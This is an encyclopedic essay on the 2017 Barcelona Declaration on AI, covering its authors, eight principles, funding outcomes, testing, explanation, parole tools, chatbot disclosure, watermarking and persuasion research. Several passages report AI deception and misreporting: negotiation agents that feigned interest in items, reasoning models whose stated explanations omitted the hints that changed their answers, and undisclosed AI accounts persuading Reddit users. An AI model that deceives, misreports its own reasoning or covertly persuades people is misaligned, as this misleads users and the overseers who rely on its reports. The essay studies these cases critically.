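# The 2017 Barcelona Declaration on the Proper Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence in Europe

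## Where the declaration came from and what kind of text it is

The Barcelona Declaration for the Proper Development and Usage of Artificial Intelligence in Europe is a short statement of principles dated 8 March 2017. Two artificial intelligence (AI) researchers based in Barcelona, Luc Steels and Ramon López de Mántaras, organised the meeting that produced it, and most participants signed it. The signatories ask European funding agencies and companies to spend much more on AI. They also want conditions on its use: openness about what the technology cannot do, testing before release, explanations for people affected by automated decisions, chatbots that do not pass for human, clear rules for autonomous machines, and continued training of human experts. The Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information, published in April 2024, is an unrelated text.

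Steels and López de Mántaras (2018) give the fullest record of the declaration in *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, a paper in *AI Communications* that reprints its eight numbered points with comments on each. They call it a code of conduct for researchers and application developers, but that describes only part of it. In point 2 the signatories ask for funding, in point 4 they propose a European agency, or a network of national ones, to validate AI systems, and in point 6 they suggest that labelling could become mandatory. No developer can do any of that alone. The text also has no procedure for checking whether signatories keep to it. It is closer to an open letter from people in the field to those who control budgets and make laws, with some advice to colleagues.

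### The authors and the meeting

Steels, a Belgian, studied linguistics in Antwerp and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Luc Steels* (2019), a biographical note from the Berlin arts centre HKW, he founded the AI laboratory of the Free University of Brussels in 1983 and became founding director of Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris in 1996. From 2011 he was a research professor in Barcelona, where he built AI models of how languages evolve.

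López de Mántaras directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of the Spanish National Research Council from 2007 to 2019. According to his institute page, *Prof. Dr. Ramon Lopez de Mantaras*, in 1979–80 he developed the first expert system in Spain, a program for designing electrical power transformers. An expert system applies knowledge that engineers have collected from human specialists. His later work includes SaxEx, which turns a flat rendering of a jazz ballad into an expressive one by reusing solutions from similar earlier cases.

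Both men learned to build AI systems when this largely meant writing human knowledge into them by hand, and the declaration reflects much of that outlook. But they were not hostile to learning from data. López de Mántaras published on machine learning for decades and advised BigML, a machine learning company whose president spoke at the Barcelona meeting. Both had edited *AI Communications*. Steels was its founding editor with Bob Wielinga, according to EurAI's *Distinguished Service Award 2022* (2022), and López de Mántaras ran it from 1992 to 1996. Their 2018 paper is good evidence for the declaration's wording and the meeting's programme, but its account of the declaration's effects is the testimony of two advocates.

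The meeting took place on 7 and 8 March 2017 at CosmoCaixa, a science museum in Barcelona. It was part of B·Debate, a series of scientific debates that Biocat, a Catalan life sciences organisation, runs with the "la Caixa" Foundation. The first day was a small workshop. Marcello Pelillo, a computer scientist from Venice, and Hector Geffner, an AI researcher at Barcelona's Pompeu Fabra University, opened a session on whether AI was ready for large-scale use. Camilo Cristancho, a political scientist, and Antoni Roig, a constitutional lawyer, opened another on AI's effects on society.

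Slides that Geffner (2017) prepared for the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good*, give some idea of the range of opinion there. Geffner credited machine learning with impressive applications but faulted it for lacking flexibility, understanding and explanation, a view close to the declaration's. He also made an argument that does not appear in the declaration, calling free-market ideology the elephant in the room and doubting that anyone could have good AI while ignoring politics.

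The public attended on the second day. Carme Torras, a roboticist who also writes science fiction, spoke about AI in film and literature. Guus Schreiber and Walter Daelemans presented advances in knowledge-based AI, and Joan Serrà and Francisco Martín presented advances in machine learning. Cornelius Puschmann and Walter Quattrociocchi spoke about social media, and Francesca Rossi spoke about good practice in developing AI. Francesca Bria, Barcelona's commissioner for digital innovation, spoke about technology for a democratic city. After a panel discussion, Steels presented the declaration and the signing began.

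It is hard to tell how far the participants shaped the text. *Invitation to B-debate, Barcelona 8 March 2017* (2017), an announcement from ODYCCEUS, a research project to which Steels belonged, already gave the manifesto's title and called the manifesto the main outcome of the debate. *Global experts agree on declaration for proper use and development*, a news item from the organiser Biocat, credits the assembled experts with drafting it. Both can be true if Steels and López de Mántaras arrived with a draft, but no account of the meeting describes what changed.

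It is also unclear who signed the declaration. Steels and López de Mántaras write that "most of the participants" signed, and they refer readers to a web page at the IIIA that stayed open for new signatures. Neither they nor the organisers give names or a total. There is no reliable public figure for how many people signed, and a speaker's place on the programme doesn't prove that he or she signed.

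### Eight points or six

People who read about the declaration in Spanish may find a different list. The organisers' synopsis of the meeting, B·Debate's *Inteligencia artificial* (2017), presents a code of conduct with six principles, then adds the appeal for investment.

| Full text of the declaration | Organisers' Spanish synopsis |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | No counterpart |
| 2. Investment | Closing paragraph, outside the six |
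| 3. Prudence | *Prudencia* (prudence) |
| 4. Reliability | *Fiabilidad* (reliability) |
| 5. Accountability | *Transparencia* (transparency) |
| 6. Identity | *Responsabilidad* (responsibility) |
| 7. Autonomy | *Autonomía restringida* (constrained autonomy) |
| 8. Maintaining human knowledge | *El papel humano* (the human role) |

Most of the synopsis's cuts are harmless, but two of the principles it renames also lose content. Under "accountability", the full text gives people a right to an explanation and a right to challenge the decision. The synopsis calls this "transparency" and keeps only the explanation. Under "identity", the full text requires that people can recognise an AI system and trace whoever is responsible for it. The synopsis calls this "responsibility" and keeps the recognition, but oddly drops the tracing, which is the part that would justify the new name. Biocat's news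 item has an even shorter list: prudence, transparency, responsibility and reliability.

The declaration's wording may also have changed. Under prudence, the synopsis includes a remark that some problems of AI may never be solved, but the 2018 reprint does not. Either the writer of the synopsis added it or the authors later took it out.

### Why the authors wanted it

ODYCCEUS's invitation raised three concerns as questions, which the 2018 paper develops. The first was about democracy. Social media algorithms affect who talks to whom and which claims spread, and critics held them partly responsible for polarisation, which makes collective action on matters like climate change harder. The second was about opaque decisions. Job applicants complained that automated filters focused on inessential features of a CV, and courts were using AI in parole decisions whose basis nobody could determine.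 The third was about machines that act on their own decisions, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and who is responsible for the damage. Steels and López de Mántaras contrasted these present harms with the fear that machines will overtake humanity, which they thought far-fetched.

The specialists were more sceptical of the worry about social media than of any other, although it had a whole session of the public day. According to B·Debate, Puschmann thought filter bubbles (the narrowing of what people see to what they already like) did not deserve excessive concern. Quattrociocchi, whose research had found clear echo chambers online, said it was still debated whether algorithms create such bubbles or people do so by inclination. The synopsis also describes an experiment in which more than half of a group of Facebook users had not known that an algorithm chose their news feed.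 They were surprised and angry to learn this, but some months later they were about as satisfied as before and used Facebook more. None of this shows that the algorithms are harmless, but the case for the declaration was stronger on parole and hiring than on polarisation.

The authors also wanted to be heard. They thought that existing efforts were mainly Anglo-American, and that social scientists, lawyers and business consultancies dominated the discussion of AI ethics, with too little input from the Europeans who built the systems. *Guiding the smart growth of artificial intelligence* (2018), a release from the journal's publisher, merges these two complaints into a narrower one about "US and UK social scientists". The authors' own programme was more mixed than their complaint might suggest, since a political scientist and a constitutional lawyer led half of the workshop.

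The Barcelona Declaration names four existing efforts as examples. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, had produced 23 principles two months earlier, some of them about superintelligence. The engineers' association IEEE was running a global programme on the ethics of autonomous systems, and technology companies had formed the Partnership on AI. The European Union had passed its General Data Protection Regulation, which, according to the declaration, includes a right to an explanation. The declaration differs from the Asilomar list mainly in that it addresses a European audience and deals with systems already in use. Geffner asked on his slides how to make the Asilomar principles more than good intentions, and the same question applies to the declaration.

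### Three kinds of AI

Point 1 of the declaration divides AI by where a system gets its knowledge. In knowledge-based AI, specialists report the concepts and rules they use, and engineers turn these into software, as in López de Mántaras's program for designing transformers. In data-driven AI, the declaration's name for machine learning, a statistical algorithm extracts patterns from records of human activity. A speech recognition program, for example, adjusts a large set of numerical parameters until its output fits the recordings it learns from, without anyone writing down what separates one vowel from another. Hybrid AI combines the two. The declaration contains no example, but a self-driving car would qualify if it used a trained network to pick out signs and pedestrians, and then hand-written traffic rules to determine what it may do.

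The signatories thought knowledge-based AI was most successful at intellectual work such as expert problem solving, and data-driven AI at tasks that call for intuition, perception or robotic action. They wrote that only a combination of the two would realise the full potential of AI.

The difference between knowledge-based AI and deep learning matters for ethical rules. Suppose a bank's program refuses somebody a loan. If the program applies written rules, the bank can find the rule that decided the case, and the customer can dispute it. If the program is a deep learning network, the bank can find only a mass of parameters. Steels and López de Mántaras point out that builders of expert systems had developed methods of explanation in the 1980s, while it was still very unclear in 2018 how anyone could explain the decisions of deep learning systems. A general duty to explain would therefore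 be fairly easy for makers of knowledge-based systems to meet, but it might keep deep learning out of some uses altogether. Lawmakers who write "AI" and mean both will misjudge what they are asking for. The point is a good one, although the authors also say elsewhere in the paper that knowledge-based systems need better explanations.

They also had a more defensive reason. By 2018 people were using "AI" for data analytics, business modelling and much of digital media, and the authors feared that their field would be blamed for fake news, hate speech or cybercrime that involved no AI. This fear was reasonable up to a point, but it is hard to reconcile with the first example in the same paper, which presents AI algorithms in social media as a possible cause of the "post-truth world".

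The declaration's division between knowledge-based and data-driven AI only partly fits the systems of 2026. The leading systems are large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and then from further training on tasks. They are plainly data-driven in where their knowledge comes from, but their uses span both sides of the division, because they also write software, prove theorems and answer specialist questions, which the signatories thought knowledge-based AI did best. The match between approach and task therefore no longer holds. Many of these models also call on ordinary software such as a database, a calculator or a proof checker. One could call the result hybrid, but I would be cautious about that description, because the hand-built part of the hybrid that the declaration points to models human expertise, which a calculator does not.

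The ethical reason for the division has held up better. A tax program with written rules can still show which rule it applied, whereas a language model's explanation of its answer is more generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer. The declaration's scheme has no place for general-purpose systems. Its signatories pictured separate applications, each with its own domain and preconditions, but a single model now drafts contracts, tutors children and writes code.

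### The call for investment

Point 2 covers the form of funding as well as the amount. The signatories wanted a network of high-end laboratories with structural funding, meaning steady support for an institution rather than grants for single projects. They also wanted enough training to produce a significant number of "AI engineers", better conditions for new companies, and open resources that anyone could build on: collections of text, software frameworks, and ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. The case for public money is strongest for these resources, because many of them serve only one language or culture, and a company with a world market has little reason to build them for a small language or culture.

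In the following year and a half, France announced an AI plan worth 1.5 billion euros, and the German government was preparing its own. In April 2018 twenty-five European countries, listed in Digital Watch's *European countries sign declaration on AI cooperation*, agreed to work together on AI research and on AI's social and legal consequences. The European Commission opened a 20 million euro call for proposals for a shared European AI platform under Horizon 2020, then the European Union's research programme. AI4EU, a consortium led by the French company Thales, won the call. According to the Technical University of Catalonia (UPC), a partner in the project, AI4EU undertook to give users on-demand access to knowledge, algorithms, tools and computing power.

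Steels and López de Mántaras write that several countries had "heard" their call, but the fact that those countries acted after the declaration doesn't show that they acted because of it. Their paper also describes a "gold rush" in which consultancies competed with forecasts and governments made plans so as not to fall behind, which could explain the timing. The French plan grew out of a separate initiative, a parliamentary mission led by the mathematician Cédric Villani. The Horizon 2020 call is the most likely case of influence because it closely matches the declaration, even on sharing data sets and ontologies. But European AI researchers had wanted such measures for years, and Steels and López de Mántaras cite no Commission document that names the declaration as the source of the idea.

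AI4EU also met only part of the request. It provided shared resources, but through a fixed project grant, the kind of funding the signatories had hoped to get away from. The grant was 20 million euros, about one seventy-fifth of the French plan. Late in 2018 the authors welcomed the new initiatives as statements of intent, but wrote that stable funding for AI research and education in Europe was still rare.

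## Prudence, reliability and accountability: conditions for putting AI to use

After the call for investment, the declaration sets three conditions on using AI. Prudence (point 3) concerns what a system's makers and users know and are willing to admit about its limits. Reliability (point 4) requires testing to establish that the system works before many people depend on it. Accountability (point 5) requires that when a decision goes against someone, they get an explanation in language they understand and a chance to argue back.

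Suppose a hospital buys a program that decides which emergency patients can wait. Prudence means the maker tells the hospital that it had records only from adults. Reliability means someone tries the program on the hospital's own patients first. Accountability means a patient who waited six hours can find out why and object. The hospital could have any two of these without the third. López de Mántaras himself sometimes fails to separate them. In the pandemic-era barcelona.cat interview *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, he explained caution as not releasing applications before determining their biases, which is mostly a matter of testing.

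### Prudence and the Facebook bots

The signatories named prerequisites for each kind of AI. Knowledge-based AI needs human experts and enough resources to analyse and model their knowledge. Data-driven AI needs enough high-quality data and a careful choice of algorithm and parameters for each case. The signatories warned that the results would be disappointing and potentially very harmful if these prerequisites were not met. They considered the list a sketch and called for research to develop it in much more detail.

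A bank that trains its own credit model can check the prerequisites for data-driven AI, but a bank that rents a language model mostly can't, because the developer chose the data and the algorithm. The developer, in turn, doesn't know what the bank wants to use the model for. Prudence then depends on the two sharing this information, which point 3 doesn't address.

Steels and López de Mántaras illustrate the lack of prudence with a story about Facebook. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) describes programs that bargain in English. Two parties see the same pool of books, hats and balls, but each has a private list of what the items are worth, adding up to 10 points. They exchange messages and then divide the pool. If their accounts of the deal differ, both get nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 such conversations between people and trained a neural network to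 imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too easily, so they used reinforcement learning to train it further. They had it bargain with a copy of itself and reinforced whatever earned points.

When both copies went on learning, their messages drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore kept one copy fixed, and after every four reinforcement updates they added one update on the human conversations. The paper covers the drift in a few sentences and doesn't mention a shutdown.

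Press coverage was all about the drift. Fast Company asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. The Sun reported that Facebook had shut off the experiment after two robots began speaking their own language, and compared it to the plot of *The Terminator*. Fast Company's remark that the researchers "stopped it" has some basis, since they changed the training to prevent the drift. But this was a routine repair, and the published results come from the repaired version.

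Steels and López de Mántaras put most of the blame on the media. They also warn against an "old AI disease", reading intentions such as deception into a program that only appears to deceive. Lewis and colleagues were partly responsible for this reading. They wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive", because the programs sometimes asked for an item that was worthless to them and later gave it up as a concession. The tactic is clear in the transcripts, but the experiment didn't test whether the network had any representation of what its partner believed.

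### Underestimating progress

Point 3 warns only against expecting too much. In 2018 the authors went further and wrote that newcomers to the field "heavily underestimate" the difficulty of real AI and that hype would undoubtedly bring a new AI winter, a period in which disappointed funders withdraw. In *Towards Artificial Intelligence*, López de Mántaras (2018) wrote that machines still could not understand the deep meaning of language or interpret a visual scene. He thought that to answer questions robustly on virtually any topic, they would need common sense gained by interacting with an environment, and new formal languages for encoding knowledge about objects, situations and actions.

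These judgements have not held up well. Within about five years the public was asking language models about virtually any topic, and those models had learned mostly from text, without the formal encoding. No AI winter came. One can still argue that the models lack *deep* understanding, but the word "deep" makes the claim very hard to test, and the practical forecast was wrong. Such mistakes do harm too, because a government that expects machines to stay bad at language won't prepare for them to improve.

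The demand that people know what a system needs and where it fails still stands, but this suggests that prudence should apply equally to claims about what AI cannot do. The one-line summary that the authors added in 2018 is better on this point than the declaration itself, because it calls for honesty about strengths as well as limitations.

### Why a test set is not enough

The signatories argued that society should test AI, particularly in medicine and robotics, as it does other artificial systems. Engineers had developed verification and validation procedures for knowledge-based systems in the 1980s and 1990s. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what people need in real use. The signatories thought data-driven AI still lacked such procedures. Developers do test trained systems on data held back from training, but a good result there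 may not carry over to real use.

Suppose a hypothetical program looks for a disease in chest X-rays. Its developers test it on 1,000 new images, half of them from sick patients. It flags 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. A clinic then uses it to screen 1,000 people, 10 of whom are sick.

| | Test set | Clinic | Clinic with a different scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick / healthy | 500 / 500 | 10 / 990 | 10 / 990 |
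| Correct alarms | 450 | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 8% | 3% |

The fall from 90% to 8% came only from the change in the mix of patients, so anyone who knew how rare the disease was could have calculated it in advance. The different scanner is a harder problem, because its effect cannot be calculated from the test set. Its images differ slightly from those in the training data, and the program now catches only 60% of the sick and clears only 80% of the healthy. The clinic has to measure those two figures by trying the program on its own patients.

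The Facebook experiment contains a real example, although Steels and López de Mántaras don't use it. Lewis and colleagues tried their most heavily optimised bargainer on scenarios that they had kept out of training. With a simulated partner, it reached a deal in 94.4% of conversations and averaged 8.3 points. With people, it reached a deal in 57.2% and averaged 4.6. The program tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. That worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. (The researchers had told these people that they were bargaining with other humans, which the declaration's sixth point would rule out.)

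### Agencies to approve AI

The signatories proposed European or national agencies with the authority to validate AI applications before they came into widespread use. These agencies would start work once adequate methods existed. The declaration suggests a candidate, an agency for robotics and AI that it says the European Parliament had "recently decided to create". Parliament had only recommended that the European Commission set up such an agency, as the authors' own commentary correctly states.

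By 2018 nobody had put a certification mechanism in place. The authors expected it to take considerable time before certifying AI became as uncontroversial as certifying a new refrigerator or a new medicine. An inspector checks a refrigerator against a fixed specification, whereas a regulator approves a medicine for a particular condition after trials on patients. The X-ray program is more like the medicine, because its value depends on which patients it is used for. In his interview with barcelona.cat, López de Mántaras proposed a check before sale, closer to the technical inspection of vehicles. Vehicle inspections also recur, which would suit software that its makers keep changing. None of these approaches suits a general-purpose model well, since nobody can list its uses beforehand.

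### Testing in 2025 and 2026

An agency that opened today would have much better tests than one opened in 2017. Some of the best known come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the real-world meaning of benchmark results "remains unclear". They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains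 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

A time horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage score, but its margin of error is wide. In January METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can tolerate an error of that size, but it would be harder for an agency that has to pass or fail a particular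 system.

Success rates in real work are also lower than the benchmarks suggest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how coding agents perform inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The rate was 79% for checking training runs but only about 25% for complex inference coding, which is work on the software that runs trained models. A buyer could learn very little about any one of these jobs from an average across them.

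Automatic checks can miss faults in AI-written code. An unsigned digest, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The rejected code worked, but it was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. Models do worse on tasks that have no automatic check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Newer models have improved here too, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

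Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability instead of using METR's direct measurements, and some of the tasks that employees set may be impossible for anyone. But even if the true ratio were a tenth of his, the benchmark horizons would still be about three times as long.

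Approval would also require a much stricter standard than success half the time. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If a skilled person has to do each task once for comparison, and each takes eight hours, the human work alone takes 24,000 hours, or about twelve working years. Good methods now exist for testing systems on short tasks with checkable answers, but the systems that most need approval increasingly do long tasks.

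### The argument for explanations

Point 5 contains an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. People affected by an AI system's decision should be able to get an explanation they understand and to challenge the decision with reasoned arguments.
2. AI systems, particularly data-driven ones, cannot currently give such an explanation, because their decisions rest on a large set of statistically derived parameters.
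3. Therefore nobody should put these systems into widespread use until there is a solution.

The conclusion follows only if nobody else can supply the explanation. A loan officer who considers a program's score but decides for herself can give her own reasons. If she follows the score every time, her reasons are a formality. So the argument is strongest where the program effectively decides, but the declaration doesn't distinguish this case from one where a person decides with the program's help.

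B·Debate's synopsis of the Barcelona meeting includes an objection to the first premise from Pierre Baldi, a machine learning researcher who was not on the programme. Baldi said that people use and trust their brains all the time without any idea of how they work. His remark seems to come from a *Nature* article that the synopsis links to. Marcello Pelillo, who spoke at the meeting, replied in effect that some decisions, such as those of a judge or a social institution, still need reasons, and that explanations help protect individual autonomy and dignity.

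Baldi is right that people rarely demand an account of the mechanism. A judge doesn't have to explain how their brain reached a ruling, but does have to give reasons. A lawyer can check whether the facts in those reasons are true, whether they support the ruling, and whether the judge applied the same reasons in similar cases. The stated reasons may be rationalisations too, but they commit the judge to something that a higher court can examine. Baldi's objection therefore holds against a demand to see inside the machine, which is more than point 5 requires. It also holds where people need only good results, as in speech recognition, but not for parole decisions.

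### Parole

Steels and López de Mántaras use parole as a main example, and they say the decisions are obscure because of "the black box nature of deep learning". They cite a paper about human-like biases in language data, which has nothing to do with parole. The tool at the centre of the American controversy was COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. It dates from the 1990s and did not use deep learning. Its maker's guide describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of factors such as age, age at first arrest and history of violence. Defendants couldn't see how it reached their scores because the company treated the weights as a trade secret.

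The example therefore supports a rule requiring disclosure, which would have opened COMPAS to inspection, more than a rule against unexplainable deep learning, which would not have applied to it. ProPublica's 2016 accusation of bias didn't depend on an explanation of the scores either. Its journalists compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in a Florida county with their later records. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. The company disputed that this was the right measure of fairness. The journalists found the disparity by checking outcomes, which belongs under reliability.

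López de Mántaras later told a story about such a tool in the barcelona.cat interview. An African-American prisoner appealed against a refusal of parole and asked for the reasons. The judge had only followed the machine's advice, the authorities could not give reasons, and the prisoner won. López de Mántaras names no case, and the best-known one, *State v. Loomis*, differs from his account. Eric Loomis challenged a prison sentence, not a refusal of parole, the sentencing judge had given other grounds besides the COMPAS score, and Loomis lost. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016, although it told courts not to let a score decide a case and required written warnings about the tool's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

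The story may be partly based on the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whose parole board denied him parole in 2016 after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez had found an error in one of the answers used to calculate the score but couldn't learn how much it affected the result. The board released him after a later hearing. His case is a better argument for point 5 than the one in the interview, because he had a specific error to contest and no way to show that it mattered. Loomis's case shows that a court may accept a secret formula if a human judge has other reasons for the decision.

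### Why A and not B?

Steels and López de Mántaras wanted explanations to be justifications, not just traces of the steps a program took. One form they suggest is contrastive explanation, which answers "why A and not B?" Suppose a risk score gives 3 points for each earlier conviction and 5 points to anyone under 25, and that 10 points or more means high risk. A 23-year-old with two convictions scores 11. A trace would show how the points add up, while a contrastive explanation would add that with one conviction he would have scored 8 and avoided the high-risk label. He can then see that the second conviction put him over the threshold, and dispute it if it belongs to another man with the same name.

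It would be equally correct to answer that at 25 he would have scored 6. Whoever writes the explanation chooses which contrast to offer, and may choose the one that sounds more respectable. The authors add that explanations should be selective and focus on the most relevant features, but this leaves the choice open. A contrastive explanation also shows only what a decision depended on. It does not justify the decision, because it does not establish whether a parole board *should* count a man's youth against him.

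It does weaken the second premise, though. Anyone who can run a program can change one input and see whether the output changes, even if the program is a deep network. This works well for a form with twenty answers but much less well for an X-ray, where it is unclear what changing "one thing" would mean. López de Mántaras suggested training a second, simpler and more transparent system to emulate the deep one. But the explanation then describes the simpler system, and the two may disagree on the unusual cases that people appeal.

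Language models pose a different problem because they readily produce explanations that anyone can follow but that may not be true. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether such explanations were true. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

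Other Anthropic researchers traced how a smaller model internally added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the percentages may well have changed.

An explanation of this kind would satisfy the wording of point 5. The borrower would understand it and could argue against it without addressing what had actually decided her case. The bank could test whether the stated reason affected the decision by changing that detail in her application and running the model again.

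## Machine identity, limited autonomy and the human role

Point 6 of the declaration is about chatbots that pose as people to spread false facts, manipulate political opinion or extort money. The signatories thought AI had made such programs realistic enough to mislead unsuspecting users. They demanded that people always be able to tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI system, and that they be able to trace whoever is responsible for the AI system.

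A system can meet the demand for disclosure or the demand for traceability without meeting both. If a bank's assistant goes by Laura and is never identified as a program, the bank has not disclosed that it is a machine, but the customer still knows which bank to complain to. An account labelled "automated" meets the disclosure demand even if nobody can find its owner. Disclosure helps the person in the conversation immediately, while traceability mostly helps a court or regulator afterwards.

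### Google Duplex

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones restaurants and other businesses to make bookings. Duplex put "uh"s into its speech and did not say that it was a program. After a backlash, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself in future. Steels and López de Mántaras used Duplex as a test case. They proposed a law requiring every AI system to identify itself at the start of a conversation, which would also let people refuse such calls.

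The objection to Duplex is that the restaurant employee had no chance to decide whether to talk to a machine. That is a good reason for disclosure, but it differs from the reasons in point 6. Nobody in this case manipulated an election or lost money, and the restaurant got a booking.

The Barcelona Declaration also argued that deception is pointless because users detect it sooner or later, but a later case suggests otherwise. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored replies to each user's apparent gender, age, ethnicity and politics. The experiment was over before the forum's moderators and users could object.

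### What a watermark can show

The signatories suggested watermarking to put point 6 into practice, and thought it could become mandatory in Europe. They didn't explain how it would work in a chat. In one common method for text, software uses a secret key before each word to divide the vocabulary in half, then nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the words from the favoured half.

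If the watermark raises the share of favoured words from 50% to 70%, a 200-word text contains about 140 of them, where chance would give 100. A human writer would almost never reach 140. A 20-word chat message contains about 14, where chance would give 10. Roughly 6% of human messages that long would also contain 14 or more, and a platform using that threshold would wrongly flag them as machine-written. The method therefore works much better for essays than for the short messages that worried the signatories.

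Watermarks are also easy to avoid. A second program can reword the text, and people who run a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) presents a way to remove watermarks from images without knowing how the watermarking scheme works. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person made the text or image, and propagandists have the most reason to remove watermarks.

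Even an intact watermark identifies only the model. Identifying the person who deployed the bot requires account records. If platforms had to verify every account holder to get them, human users would lose some anonymity too.

### Does disclosure prevent manipulation?

The case for point 6 rests partly on the premise that hidden bots change political opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a related idea on 3,160 people. They randomly assigned some to a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

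Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The result is more reassuring about AI assistants than about the bots in point 6. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the policy, whereas a bot on social media can join a thread where people are already arguing about it. The participants also presumably knew they were using a chatbot, since the researchers hid only its aim.

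Still, the open conversation worked without concealment, so disclosure alone may not prevent influence. Studies of labels suggest the same. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were just as persuasive when the label named an AI as when it named a human expert, although most participants believed the label. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were even more receptive to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI.

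One possible reason is that a label doesn't change the arguments. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they produced more information faster. Coached experts could tie with an AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Teaching people about AI may work better than labels, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from a brief lesson.

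Experiments have shown strong persuasive effects from AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of them outside studies, though a successful covert campaign would be hard to see. The stronger grounds for disclosure are therefore consent, as with Duplex, and protection from fraud that depends on a false identity. A law that presented disclosure as a defence against political persuasion would overstate its benefits.

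### The German driving rules

In point 7 the signatories asked for clear rules constraining autonomous systems, which developers could build into their applications, and for clarity about who is responsible for failures. Steels and López de Mántaras offered Germany's 20 rules for automated driving as a model and reduced them to five, with some loss of accuracy. A commission of 14 experts under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, had published the rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

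| Authors' summary | Commission's rules |
|---|---|
| Automated driving is ethically obligatory because it can reduce accidents | It "may be" ethically mandated if it can limit damage, but a legal duty to use fully automated systems is ethically questionable |
| Saving life comes before avoiding material damage | The same, and people also come before animals |
| No discrimination in saving lives | No distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and no offsetting of victims against one another, though programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable |
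| It is always clear whether human or machine is responsible | It is always clear whether driver or system has control; accountability moves from motorists to manufacturers, operators and public decision-makers |
| Cars store all data, under the driver's control | Records show who had responsibility when; keepers and users decide whether to pass on vehicle data |

The fourth row matters most for point 7. The commission kept people and companies responsible even when the system drives, and never made the machine responsible for anything.

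The authors also wrongly wrote that the guidelines were "now legally binding". The timing may have confused them, since the report came out one day before a new road traffic law took effect, according to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017). Two months later, Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017) reported that the transport ministry would implement and enforce the guidelines, but that promise didn't make them law.

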